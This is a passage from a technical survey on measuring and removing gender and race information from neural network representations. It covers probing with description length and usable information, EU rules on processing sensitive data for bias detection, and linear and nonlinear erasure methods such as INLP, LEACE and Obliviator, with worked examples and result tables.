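where α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the expectation is over weights drawn from β. KL measures how many bits it takes to describe the change from one to the other. The two codes gave similar results, and the online code is easier to use because it needs only ordinary probes.

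They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Layer 0 in the table contains ELMo's word vectors before the model takes the rest of the sentence into account:

| Layer | Labels | Accuracy | Online code, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real parts of speech | 93.7 | 173 |
| 0 | Random | 96.3 | 302 |
| 1 | Real parts of speech | 97.5 | 96 |
| 1 | Random | 91.9 | 515 |

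At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took almost twice as many bits to describe. Across ten probe designs for this layer, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, but the real labels had the shorter description length in all ten.

Description length also distinguishes trained encoders from untrained ones. On another collection of text, Voita and Titov used probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo's first layer, before and after replacing all the weights above the word vectors with random ones. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.7%, while description length rose from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. The same comparison would be useful for gender and race, because an untrained encoder also passes on information from its input. If it leaks as much about the attribute as the trained encoder does, learning the task probably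 did not make the attribute recoverable.

A long code is weaker reassurance about privacy, because someone with a million labelled examples will care more about the final accuracy than about how many examples it took to reach it. Codes for datasets of different sizes also aren't directly comparable, so an auditor should test every representation on the same people, split into the same blocks.

### Usable information

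Mutual information assumes an ideal observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this observer with a chosen family of predictors V, such as all linear probes. For a representation Z and a protected attribute A, the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any probe f in the family can achieve:

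H_V(A | Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[Z](A)],

where f[Z](A) is the probability the probe gives to the correct attribute. If H_V(A | ∅) is the lowest loss without access to Z, the *usable information*, or V-information, is

I_V(Z → A) = H_V(A | ∅) − H_V(A | Z).

If the family V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be much lower. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1. They have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, and all four combinations are equally common. No linear probe can achieve a lower log loss than guessing, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. A small nonlinear network can compare the signs and recover gender perfectly, so the usable information for such networks is one bit.

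Usable information can also increase from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds no information in the classical sense but makes the contents readable. An encoder can likewise make gender easier for a linear probe to find than it was in the input.

Xu and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, training an encoder against an adversary minimises the information about the protected attribute that predictors in the adversary's own family can use. They then tested such encoders with probes from other families on three datasets, where the attribute was gender, age, or a combination of the two. The encoders usually leaked least to the kind of probe they had been trained against. One encoder, trained against predictors that compare each person with the training examples, produced vectors that looked evenly mixed, but a two-layer network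 still recovered the attribute with an AUROC of 0.857.

A statement about usable information must therefore specify the family of probes. Xu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The bound shrinks as the sample grows but is larger for more complex families, so an auditor who allows for stronger probes needs labelled data from more people. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version of usable information, which can exclude information already available from another variable, such as the task label.

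### Why a low score is only a lower bound

Apart from sampling error, a probe's accuracy is only a lower bound on leakage. If one probe is right 55% of the time, a better one may reach 60% or 90%.

Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of their probe on the model trained on the full COCO dataset:

| Probe | Data for training the probe | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All | 68.82 ± 0.35 |
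| 2 layers, 100 units | All | 70.83 ± 0.58 |
| 2 layers, 300 units | All | 71.03 ± 0.52 |
| 4 layers, 300 units | All | 70.46 ± 0.36 |
| 4 layers, 300 units | 75% | 69.93 ± 0.51 |
| 4 layers, 300 units | 50% | 69.89 ± 0.98 |
| 4 layers, 300 units | 25% | 68.54 ± 1.10 |

The model's leakage was the same in every row, but the estimates differ by up to 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues used a four-layer probe for their main results, although a two-layer one did slightly better. The difference is within the margins of error, but it shows that a bigger probe doesn't necessarily give a tighter bound. More data seems to help, and the accuracy may not have levelled off even with the full dataset.

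They concluded that the estimate is robust, which is fair for networks of this type, but seven similar probes could all miss the same information. The margins only describe how much one kind of probe varies, not how far it falls short of the best one. Trying more kinds of probe raises the bound if the auditor chooses among them on the validation set, since the highest of many test scores may be high by chance.

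### Where the attribute labels come from

Every probe needs to know the protected attribute of the people it learns from, and errors in those labels change the result. Suppose a dataset has two groups of equal size, and a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random. A probe that identifies the true attribute with accuracy p will then appear to have the accuracy

½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true accuracy of 70% appears as 66%, so random errors hide a fifth of the leakage.

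Labeling errors that follow a pattern can raise a probe's score. If the model that supplied the race labels for the DIAL tweets mistook a white author's dialect for African-American English, a probe could make the same mistake from the same words and be scored as correct, so a high score would partly measure agreement between the two models.

Liu and colleagues sorted the hospital's administrative records of race into five categories by searching for keywords. Entries containing "Portuguese" became white, those containing "Latino" became Hispanic, and those that matched none of the named groups became "other". They excluded patients whose race was unknown. They warn that such records can be incomplete and vary between institutions, and they treat race as an administrative category. Their probes therefore measure how well one can recover the hospital's entry, and that entry may differ from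 how patients describe themselves.

Most gender probes distinguish only men and women. Wang and colleagues did so because of the available annotations, and COCO's caption writers could judge gender only by appearance. Such a probe can't measure what a representation reveals about people who are neither. Adding a third category helps only if it includes enough people. With 50 such people in the test set, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 50% extends about 14 points in each direction.

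### What EU law permits

Getting better labels usually requires asking people or consulting their records, and European law restricts this for race. The General Data Protection Regulation lists racial or ethnic origin among its "special categories" of personal data. Sex and gender are not on the list, so the ordinary rules for personal data apply to them.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, widened the EU AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias and moved it from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. The exception previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or put them on the market. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. For those newly covered, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental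 rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The extension allows them to look for bias but does not require it.

The processing must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, with up-to-date security and privacy measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
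- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

A company can run the probing procedure under these rules. Pseudonyms are enough to keep each person's records in one set, and a probe for race needs real people's race labels unless synthetic cases would work as well. Outside audits are harder because the ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a company from simply giving race labels to an independent researcher. The duty to delete may also make it hard to repeat a test on the same people after the next model update.

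EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data. Many more organisations may now use the exception, so such data could leak or be misused in more places. But all of these organisations must meet the six conditions, which the European Union describes as the same safeguards as before. The exception also applies before the main duties for high-risk systems, so that providers can start testing for bias early. For AI in regulated products, those duties begin on 2 August 2028.

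## Linear erasure, from one gender direction to closed-form removal

Unlike adversarial training, which changes the encoder, linear erasure edits the vectors the encoder produces, usually by multiplying each one by a fixed matrix. In 2016, researchers removed a single gender direction, which they had derived from pairs of words such as "she" and "he". By 2023, researchers had a formula for the smallest edit that prevents any linear probe from beating a constant guess, at least on the data used to compute the edit.

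### A gender direction in word vectors

These methods started with word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector and give similar vectors to words with similar uses. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers that the word2vec algorithm learned from Google News articles. In these vectors, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", but also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

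They took the differences within ten pairs, such as she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and found that one direction explained most of the variation among them. If g is a vector of length one in that direction, *neutralising* a word vector w means replacing it with

w − (w · g) g

and rescaling the result to length one. They neutralised words such as "nurse", which have no gender by definition, and kept the gender of words such as "queen". A second step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally far from both.

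Crowd workers then judged the 150 word pairs that best matched the relationship between "she" and "he". Most workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs from the original vectors and 6% from the corrected ones. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to…" with "nurse", and the corrected ones completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

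Bolukbasi and colleagues also described *indirect bias*, in which two gender-neutral words are close because both lean towards the same gender. For example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". After the correction, "receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the five occupations closest to "softball", but the list still included "bookkeeper", which is one of the occupations closest to "she".

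### Gender after the direction is gone

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that gender associations had survived the correction in many more words than "bookkeeper". They took the 500 words that leaned most strongly towards "he" in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most strongly towards "she", leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then sorted the corrected vectors for these words into two clusters using k-means, an algorithm that needs no labels. The clusters matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words.

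In a second test, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others. They ran both tests on GN-GloVe too, a 2018 method that trains word vectors to concentrate gender in their last number, which the user then drops. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Vectors | Clustering | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, original | 99.9 | 98.25 |
| word2vec, neutralised | 92.5 | 88.88 |
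| GloVe, ordinary training | 100 | 98.65 |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6 | 96.53 |

Neutralising moves each word along g but hardly changes its distance from most other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens CVs could still learn to prefer one group of words to the other.

Gonen and Goldberg chose the most strongly gendered words, so these percentages don't describe the whole vocabulary. Their classifier was nonlinear, but their clustering result shows that linear probes can also find gender information after g is removed. K-means with two clusters assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat. A linear rule can therefore sort those 1,000 words with the same 92.5% accuracy.

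### Repeating the projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let probes find the directions instead of choosing them by hand. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), works like this for two groups:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from the vectors. Call its weights w.
2. Replace every vector x with x − (w · x / w · w) w. The new vector has no component along w, so the probe can no longer tell people apart.
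3. Train a new probe on the new vectors and repeat, until no linear probe does better than guessing.

A probe's *nullspace* is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. Each round removes one more dimension, and the rounds combine into a single projection onto the vectors in every probe's nullspace. The user applies this projection between the encoder and the head, then retrains the head.

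On GloVe word vectors, a linear probe's accuracy for gender fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and to 49.3% after 35. By comparison, removing the differences within the ten word pairs from 2016 left it at 80.7%. A network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% after 35 rounds.

Ravfogel and colleagues then turned to people, using Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. A linear classifier predicted the profession from word counts, from the sum of the words' FastText vectors, or from a vector computed by the language model BERT. For each profession, they took the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, and they combined the 28 differences into a root mean square. They also measured how strongly a profession's gap correlated with its share of women. The arrows show the change from before to after erasure:

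| Representation | Rounds | Accuracy for profession | True positive gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2 → 80.1 | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1 → 73.0 | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9 → 75.2 | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

The gap roughly halved for FastText and BERT, but accuracy fell by more than five points. These results come from a refined version of the method, which trains each round's probe on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession. This version also targets conditional leakage, such as information about gender among nurses.

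They also tested the method on the race-labelled tweets, using the DeepMoji encoder. With an 80/20 skew between dialect and sentiment, erasure cut the gap between the groups' true positive rates from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy on sentiment fell from 84% to 67%. On balanced data, the gap fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, and accuracy from 76% to 75%. Much of the remaining gap may have another cause, such as the network recognising sentiment less well in one dialect.

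Removing hundreds of directions may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removed only one, the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. This protected word vectors against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. But INLP did better on a test of how closely men's and women's names are associated with stereotyped words.

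### Removal as a game

INLP trains the best probe for the current vectors and then deletes the direction it uses, which isn't necessarily the deletion that hurts future probes most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched for that deletion directly. If aₙ is the attribute of person n, xₙ is their vector and ℓ is the probe's loss, the goal is to solve

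min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(aₙ, θ · P xₙ),

where θ holds the probe's weights and P is a projection that removes k directions. Training θ lowers the probe's loss, and training P raises it. This resembles adversarial training, but the encoder stays fixed and both sides of the game are linear.

When the probe is a linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction of the covariance between the vectors and the attribute. For two groups, this is the direction of the difference between their means. INLP's first regression probe generally points in a different direction, so INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary.

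No such formula exists for classifiers. The search is also awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. For example, averaging a projection that deletes a vector's first number with one that deletes its second gives a matrix that halves both. The practical method, R-LACE, allows these in-between matrices during the search and alternates small updates to θ and P.

The researchers tested it on Bias in Bios, both with BERT as it comes and with BERT fine-tuned to predict professions:

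| Model | Directions removed | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT as it comes | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 | 0.145 |
| With R-LACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 0.109 |
| With INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 | 0.137 |
| With INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0 | 96.9 | 85.1 | 0.123 |
| With R-LACE | 1 | 54.6 | 85.1 | 0.117 |
| With INLP | 100 | 53.0 | 85.0 | 0.113 |
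| Adversarial training, linear adversary | 0 | 99.2 | 84.9 | 0.124 |

Always guessing the more common gender is 53.5% accurate. R-LACE brought gender prediction close to that level by removing a single direction, while INLP had to remove about 100 and lowered BERT's accuracy on professions by seven points. During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to near chance, but new probes still recovered gender almost perfectly.

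Reducing leakage did not always make decisions fairer. In the fine-tuned model, R-LACE left a linear probe almost unable to predict gender but lowered the true positive gap only from 0.123 to 0.117. Nonlinear probes still recovered gender more than 90% of the time from word vectors treated with R-LACE.

### Why equal means stop linear probes

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) explains why removing a single direction works. It defines *linear guardedness* as the state in which no linear probe has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, and proves that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean vector.

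To see why equal means are enough, suppose a linear probe scores each person as b + w · x. If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that a group's average loss is at least what it would be if everyone in the group received the group's average score. If men and women have the same mean vector, they also have the same average score, so the probe does no better than giving everyone that score.

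For the other direction, let a be 1 for women and 0 for men, let π be the share of women, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean vectors of women and men. Start with a probe that ignores x and gives everyone the probability π of being a woman. The gradient of its average cross-entropy with respect to w is

E[(π − a) x] = π(1 − π)(μ₀ − μ₁).

If the means differ, this gradient is not zero, so a small change in w gives the probe a lower loss than the constant guess.

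The same expression with the opposite sign is the covariance between the vector and the attribute:

s = Cov(x, a) = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Linear guardedness therefore means s = 0. An edit of the form r(x) = Px + b changes the covariance to Ps, so it achieves guardedness exactly when Ps = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the zero matrix, so we choose the one that changes the vectors least.

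### The LEACE formula

Belrose and colleagues' answer, *least-squares concept erasure* or LEACE, is

r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. W = Σ^(−1/2) is a *whitening* matrix, which makes the numbers in the vectors uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the direction Ws. For two groups and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

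r(x) = x − s · [sᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s].

To see why whitening minimises the change, call the whitened numbers u₁, u₂ and so on, and rotate the axes so that only u₁ correlates with the attribute. Every number in the original and edited vectors, minus its mean, is a weighted sum of the u's. For the edited vector to be guarded, the weight on u₁ must be zero in each of its numbers. Because the u's are uncorrelated and have variance one, the mean squared change in a number is the sum of the squared changes in its weights. Setting the weight on u₁ to zero and leaving the other weights alone therefore makes the smallest change.

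This argument works for each number separately. LEACE therefore also minimises the total when some numbers matter more than others, whatever their importance.

### A worked example

Take vectors of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with mean zero and covariance matrix

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The two groups are equally large, with means (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0), so only x₁ differs between them on average.

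One way to whiten these vectors is to use u₁ = x₁ − x₂ and u₂ = x₂. The variance of u₁ is 2 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 1, the variance of u₂ is 1, and their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0. (Σ^(−1/2) gives a rotated version of these vectors and leads to the same result.) The group means of u₁ are 0.6 and −0.6, while those of u₂ are both zero, so u₁ contains everything a linear probe can use.

LEACE sets u₁ to zero. Since x₁ = u₁ + u₂ and x₂ = u₂, this changes the vector (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), and both groups now have the mean (0, 0). The mean squared change is the variance of x₁ − x₂, which is 1.

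Plain projection deletes the direction in which the means differ, turning (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). This also makes the means equal, but the mean squared change is the variance of x₁, which is 2. LEACE changes the data less because it uses the correlation between x₁ and x₂. It replaces x₁ with the best linear prediction from x₂, which here is x₂ itself.

INLP does worse than either if its probes are least-squares regressions. The first probe's weights point along Σ⁻¹s, the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction moves the group means to (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3). These still differ, so the second round removes the direction (1, 1), which leaves nothing of the representation.

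| Method | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 1 |
| Plain projection | (0, x₂) | 2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Subtracting each person's group mean | (x₁ ∓ 0.6, x₂) | 0.36 |

The last row corresponds to what Belrose and colleagues call Oracle LEACE. It changes the vectors even less, but it needs a group label for every person whose vector it edits. Ordinary LEACE needs these labels only for the people in the fitting data.

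The outputs of LEACE and plain projection both depend only on x₂, so a linear head retrained on either one, without a penalty on large weights, can make exactly the same predictions. LEACE's smaller change is therefore most useful when the existing head, or the rest of the network, has to keep working without retraining.

### LEACE on biographies and in language models

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios. It was the only method that reduced a linear probe for gender to chance accuracy while changing the vectors only slightly. R-LACE came close but was about a hundred times slower. After LEACE, the profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

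When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, its accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The refitted classifier probably used conditional leakage, since LEACE equalises the means only across the whole dataset. The three papers that used these biographies report different gaps before erasure, from 0.145 to 0.198 for BERT without fine-tuning, so their results after erasure are not directly comparable.

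Keeping edits small matters most when every layer of a network is edited, because the damage accumulates. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. They fitted the edits in layer order, because each edit changes the next layer's input. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that removed the same covariance. Removing random directions had no effect. Testing only the orthogonal projection would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

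Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can make vectors longer, as in the worked example, where (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). At certain layers of some models, the vectors grew until the computation failed. The researchers solved this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one, which preserves guardedness because both matrices satisfy Ps = 0.

### Preserving the task as well

LEACE doesn't use the task label, so it may weaken information that the head needs. SPLINCE, a method from 2025, adds a condition to prevent this. If t is the covariance between the vector and the task label, its two conditions, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes as concept erasure and preservation of the task covariance, are

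Ps = 0 and Pt = t.

Suppose t is (0.4, 0.2) in the worked example. LEACE changes it to (0.2, 0.2), halving the covariance between x₁ and the task label. The matrix that satisfies both of SPLINCE's conditions turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, x₂), which leaves t at (0.4, 0.2). Its mean squared change is 2 + 4 − 4 = 2, twice that of LEACE.

The new vector still depends only on x₂, so again a linear head retrained without a weight penalty could do just as well with either method. SPLINCE helps when the head stays fixed or is retrained with such a penalty. The two conditions also contradict each other if t points in the same direction as s, because P can't both delete a direction and preserve it. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use a version of LEACE that equalises the group means within each task label.

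### From guarded vectors to predictions

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that when a linear head chooses among more than two classes, its predictions can reveal gender even if a linear probe can't predict gender from the vectors the head uses.

The earlier example of usable information, in which two numbers have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, shows how. Its four equally common vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for women and (−1, 1) and (1, −1) for men, so both groups have the mean (0, 0). Now let a head choose among four professions by picking the highest of these scores:

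x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂.

The vector (1, 1) gets the scores 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the head predicts the first profession. It predicts the third for (−1, −1), and the second or fourth for the men. Everyone's gender can therefore be inferred from their predicted profession. This is possible because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear.

Their general theorem covers any data that linear boundaries can divide into regions containing only one group each. For such data, there is a multiclass head whose predictions reveal the attribute almost completely. The theorem shows only that this head exists, and ordinary training may never produce it. Still, a classifier that chooses among 28 professions can leak far more this way than one that makes a yes-or-no decision.

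For yes-or-no decisions, they proved that guarded vectors do not leak the attribute if guardedness is defined with probes that also give only two possible outputs. Equal means do not guarantee this stricter guardedness. In the example above, the rule "x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" selects half of the women and none of the men. Guessing "woman" for selected vectors and "man" for the rest is right for three of the four vectors, even though no linear probe has a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. Like the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, LEACE can therefore equalize average scores without achieving demographic parity.

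### New people and other probes

The mathematical guarantee covers only linear probes. Nonlinear probes can often still recover the attribute, so *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses an orthogonal version of LEACE as the first of two stages. Ravfogel and colleagues advised in 2020 that vectors treated with INLP should go only to a linear head. If several more layers follow, they may use the information the edit left behind.

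The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. LEACE makes the group means equal in that sample, but He and colleagues point out that the means may still differ among new people. They add that a linear probe fitted to the same sample with a standard loss will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so this result provides no evidence about anyone else. An auditor has to train and test the probe on people whose vectors were not used to fit the eraser.

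How well LEACE removes gender from new data depends on the size of the sample used to fit it. Suppose each vector has 300 whitened numbers and the fitting data contain 500 women and 500 men. The estimated difference between the group means then has a standard error of about √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063 in each number, or a distance of about 0.063 × √300 = 1.1 over all 300. Because LEACE removes the estimated difference instead of the true one, the groups may remain up to about one standard deviation apart among new people. A linear probe with enough training data could detect that easily. With 125,000 people in each group, roughly the size of the training set in Bias in Bios, the same rough calculation gives a distance of 0.07.

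## Erasure against nonlinear probes, 2022 to 2026

LEACE stops linear probes by giving every group the same mean vector, but a nonlinear probe can use any other difference between the groups. From 2022, researchers therefore tried to make the groups' whole distributions match. By 2026, the best methods had brought nonlinear probes for gender to within a few points of guessing on the Bias in Bios biographies. No method yet guarantees that training will remove an attribute completely.

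### Two circles with the same centre

Suppose each representation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The men's vectors lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the women's around a circle of radius 3, both centred on (0, 0). The groups have the same mean, so the data already satisfy linear guardedness and LEACE changes nothing. But a probe that computes x₁² + x₂² gets 1 for every man and 9 for every woman, so it can classify everyone's gender correctly.

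Deleting one direction still leaves gender partly predictable. If only x₁ remains, the men's values lie between −1 and 1 and the women's between −3 and 3. Guessing "woman" for values outside the men's range and "man" for the rest is right for all the men and about 78% of the women. A linear projection hides gender completely here only if it deletes both numbers.

A nonlinear edit can do much better by keeping each vector's angle and discarding its distance from the centre. Both groups then have the same even distribution of angles, so no probe can recover gender. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so a method has to find such an edit without anyone seeing the shape of the data.

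### Kernelized erasure

One approach is to add nonlinear features to the vector and then apply linear erasure. In the example, the longer vector could be (x₁, x₂, x₁² + x₂²). Its third number has a different mean in each group, and linear erasure can remove that difference.

A *kernel* makes this practical when there are very many features. It is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two vectors are and equals the dot product of their longer feature vectors. An algorithm that needs only dot products can therefore use the kernel without computing the features. For vectors of two numbers, the kernel (γ x · y + α)² corresponds to six features, and the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) corresponds to infinitely many.

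Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, used kernels to extend R-LACE, the game between a linear probe and a projection. The exact version's computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, so they approximated the kernel with a limited number of features. The game produces edited feature vectors, which other software can't use in place of the original representation. They therefore trained a network to map each original vector to one of the same length whose features match the edited ones.

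They tested their method on gender in GloVe and BERT vectors. After linear erasure, a kernel probe still recovered gender with over 99% accuracy. The method prevented probes with the same kernel from recovering gender, but probes with other kernels could still recover it. They concluded that completely removing a nonlinearly encoded attribute was still an open problem.

Linear erasure in a feature space protects only against probes that are linear in that space. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) raise this objection to kernelized erasure in general in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. In the circles example, erasing the third feature leaves x₁ and x₂ in the feature vector, so a nonlinear probe can recompute x₁² + x₂² from them.

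### Spreading each group out

FaRM, published in 2022, and its successor KRaM use a measure from data compression. If the n rows of a matrix Z are representations of d numbers each, the *rate-distortion function*

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZZᵀ)

describes how many bits it takes to store them to within an error ε. It grows with the volume the vectors occupy.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, presented KRaM, which trains a network to maximise

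R(Z | K) − λ |R(Z) − b|.

For gender, R(Z | K) is the same formula with every entry of ZZᵀ that pairs a man with a woman set to zero, and b is the rate of the original representations. The first term pushes members of the same group apart, so that closeness no longer indicates shared gender. The second term keeps the total volume roughly constant. Without it, the whole space can expand while a curved boundary still separates the groups. Shrinking the space would hide gender but also make everyone's vector nearly the same. K can contain degrees of similarity as well as zeros and ones, so KRaM also works for continuous attributes such as age.

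This objective does not guarantee erasure. Suppose the representation is a single number, +1 for every woman and −1 for every man. Replacing these signs with random ones changes neither R(Z) nor R(Z | K), because both depend only on how far each group spreads along each direction. A representation that reveals gender perfectly therefore scores the same as one that hides it. Training may rarely produce such a revealing representation, but evidence that FaRM and KRaM erase gender has to come from tests with probes.

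### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger instead penalise any difference between the groups' distributions. They use the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which compares similarities within and between groups:

MMD² = average k(man, man) + average k(woman, woman) − 2 × average k(man, woman).

With a Gaussian kernel, k is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If men's vectors are mostly near other men's and women's near other women's, the first two averages exceed the third. The MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

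Their method, LEOPARD, searches for the orthogonal projection that minimises this quantity. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer generally hides more. LEOPARD worked better after an orthogonal version of LEACE had removed the difference in means, because the search otherwise handled strong linear signals poorly.

On GloVe vectors for words with male or female associations, the two-stage version of LEOPARD with 125 dimensions reduced a nonlinear probe's accuracy in predicting gender to 51.8%, compared with 52.7% for FaRM and 53.7% for KRaM. Guessing would give 50%. LEOPARD also preserved more of the words' meaning. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64 with LEOPARD, 0.57 with FaRM and 0.58 with KRaM.

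The race-labelled tweets gave the opposite result. With 15 dimensions left, a probe recovered race 57.2% of the time and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM both did better, with 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain this by the limits of linear projections, which may have to delete many dimensions to hide an attribute that the representation encodes nonlinearly, and the two circles are an extreme case of this.

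### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues measure dependence with the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC). It is based on the covariance between pairs of functions, f of the representation and g of the attribute. In the circles example, if f is the squared distance from the centre and g is 1 for women and 0 for men, the covariance is ¼ × (9 − 1) = 2 for groups of equal size. Any nonzero covariance shows that the representation and the attribute are related.

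HSIC combines the covariances for a whole family of smooth functions. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only if the representation and attribute are independent. An estimate from n people is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH),

where K contains the similarities between their representations, L contains the similarities between their attributes, and H subtracts the averages.

Their method, Obliviator, repeats two steps:

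1. Train a small encoder whose output has a low HSIC with the attribute but a high HSIC with the original representation and the encoder's current input. If task labels are available, the output should have a high HSIC with them too.
2. Find functions of this output that covary strongly with the information worth keeping and have zero covariance with the attribute. Their values become the next encoder's input.

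The second step makes the useful information easier for the next encoder to preserve. Probing after every round produces a *utility-erasure curve*, which plots accuracy on the task against accuracy on the attribute. Comparing methods by their curves is fairer than comparing their final scores, since one method may keep more task information only because it has removed less of the attribute.

On Bias in Bios, the best earlier method left probes' accuracy on gender 8 points above guessing for BERT without fine-tuning and 14 points above for fine-tuned BERT. On the tweets, the gaps for race were 9 to 13 points. Obliviator brought the probes close to guessing in all these cases, but most of the computing time went into removing the last few points. For BERT without fine-tuning, and without profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% and 324 seconds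 to lower it from 60% to guessing.

Akbari and colleagues scored each representation by the most accurate of ten probes: three neural networks and seven support vector machines, another kind of classifier, with Gaussian kernels. A single kind of probe can miss information about gender, as one of their experiments showed. They trained a larger encoder in one step, and neural networks probing its output predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural networks, these also reached about 80%.

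### An autoencoder that receives the attribute separately

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham use a simpler objective. An encoder e turns the representation x into a code z, and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from z and the attribute c. The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the code doesn't have to contain it. Training minimises

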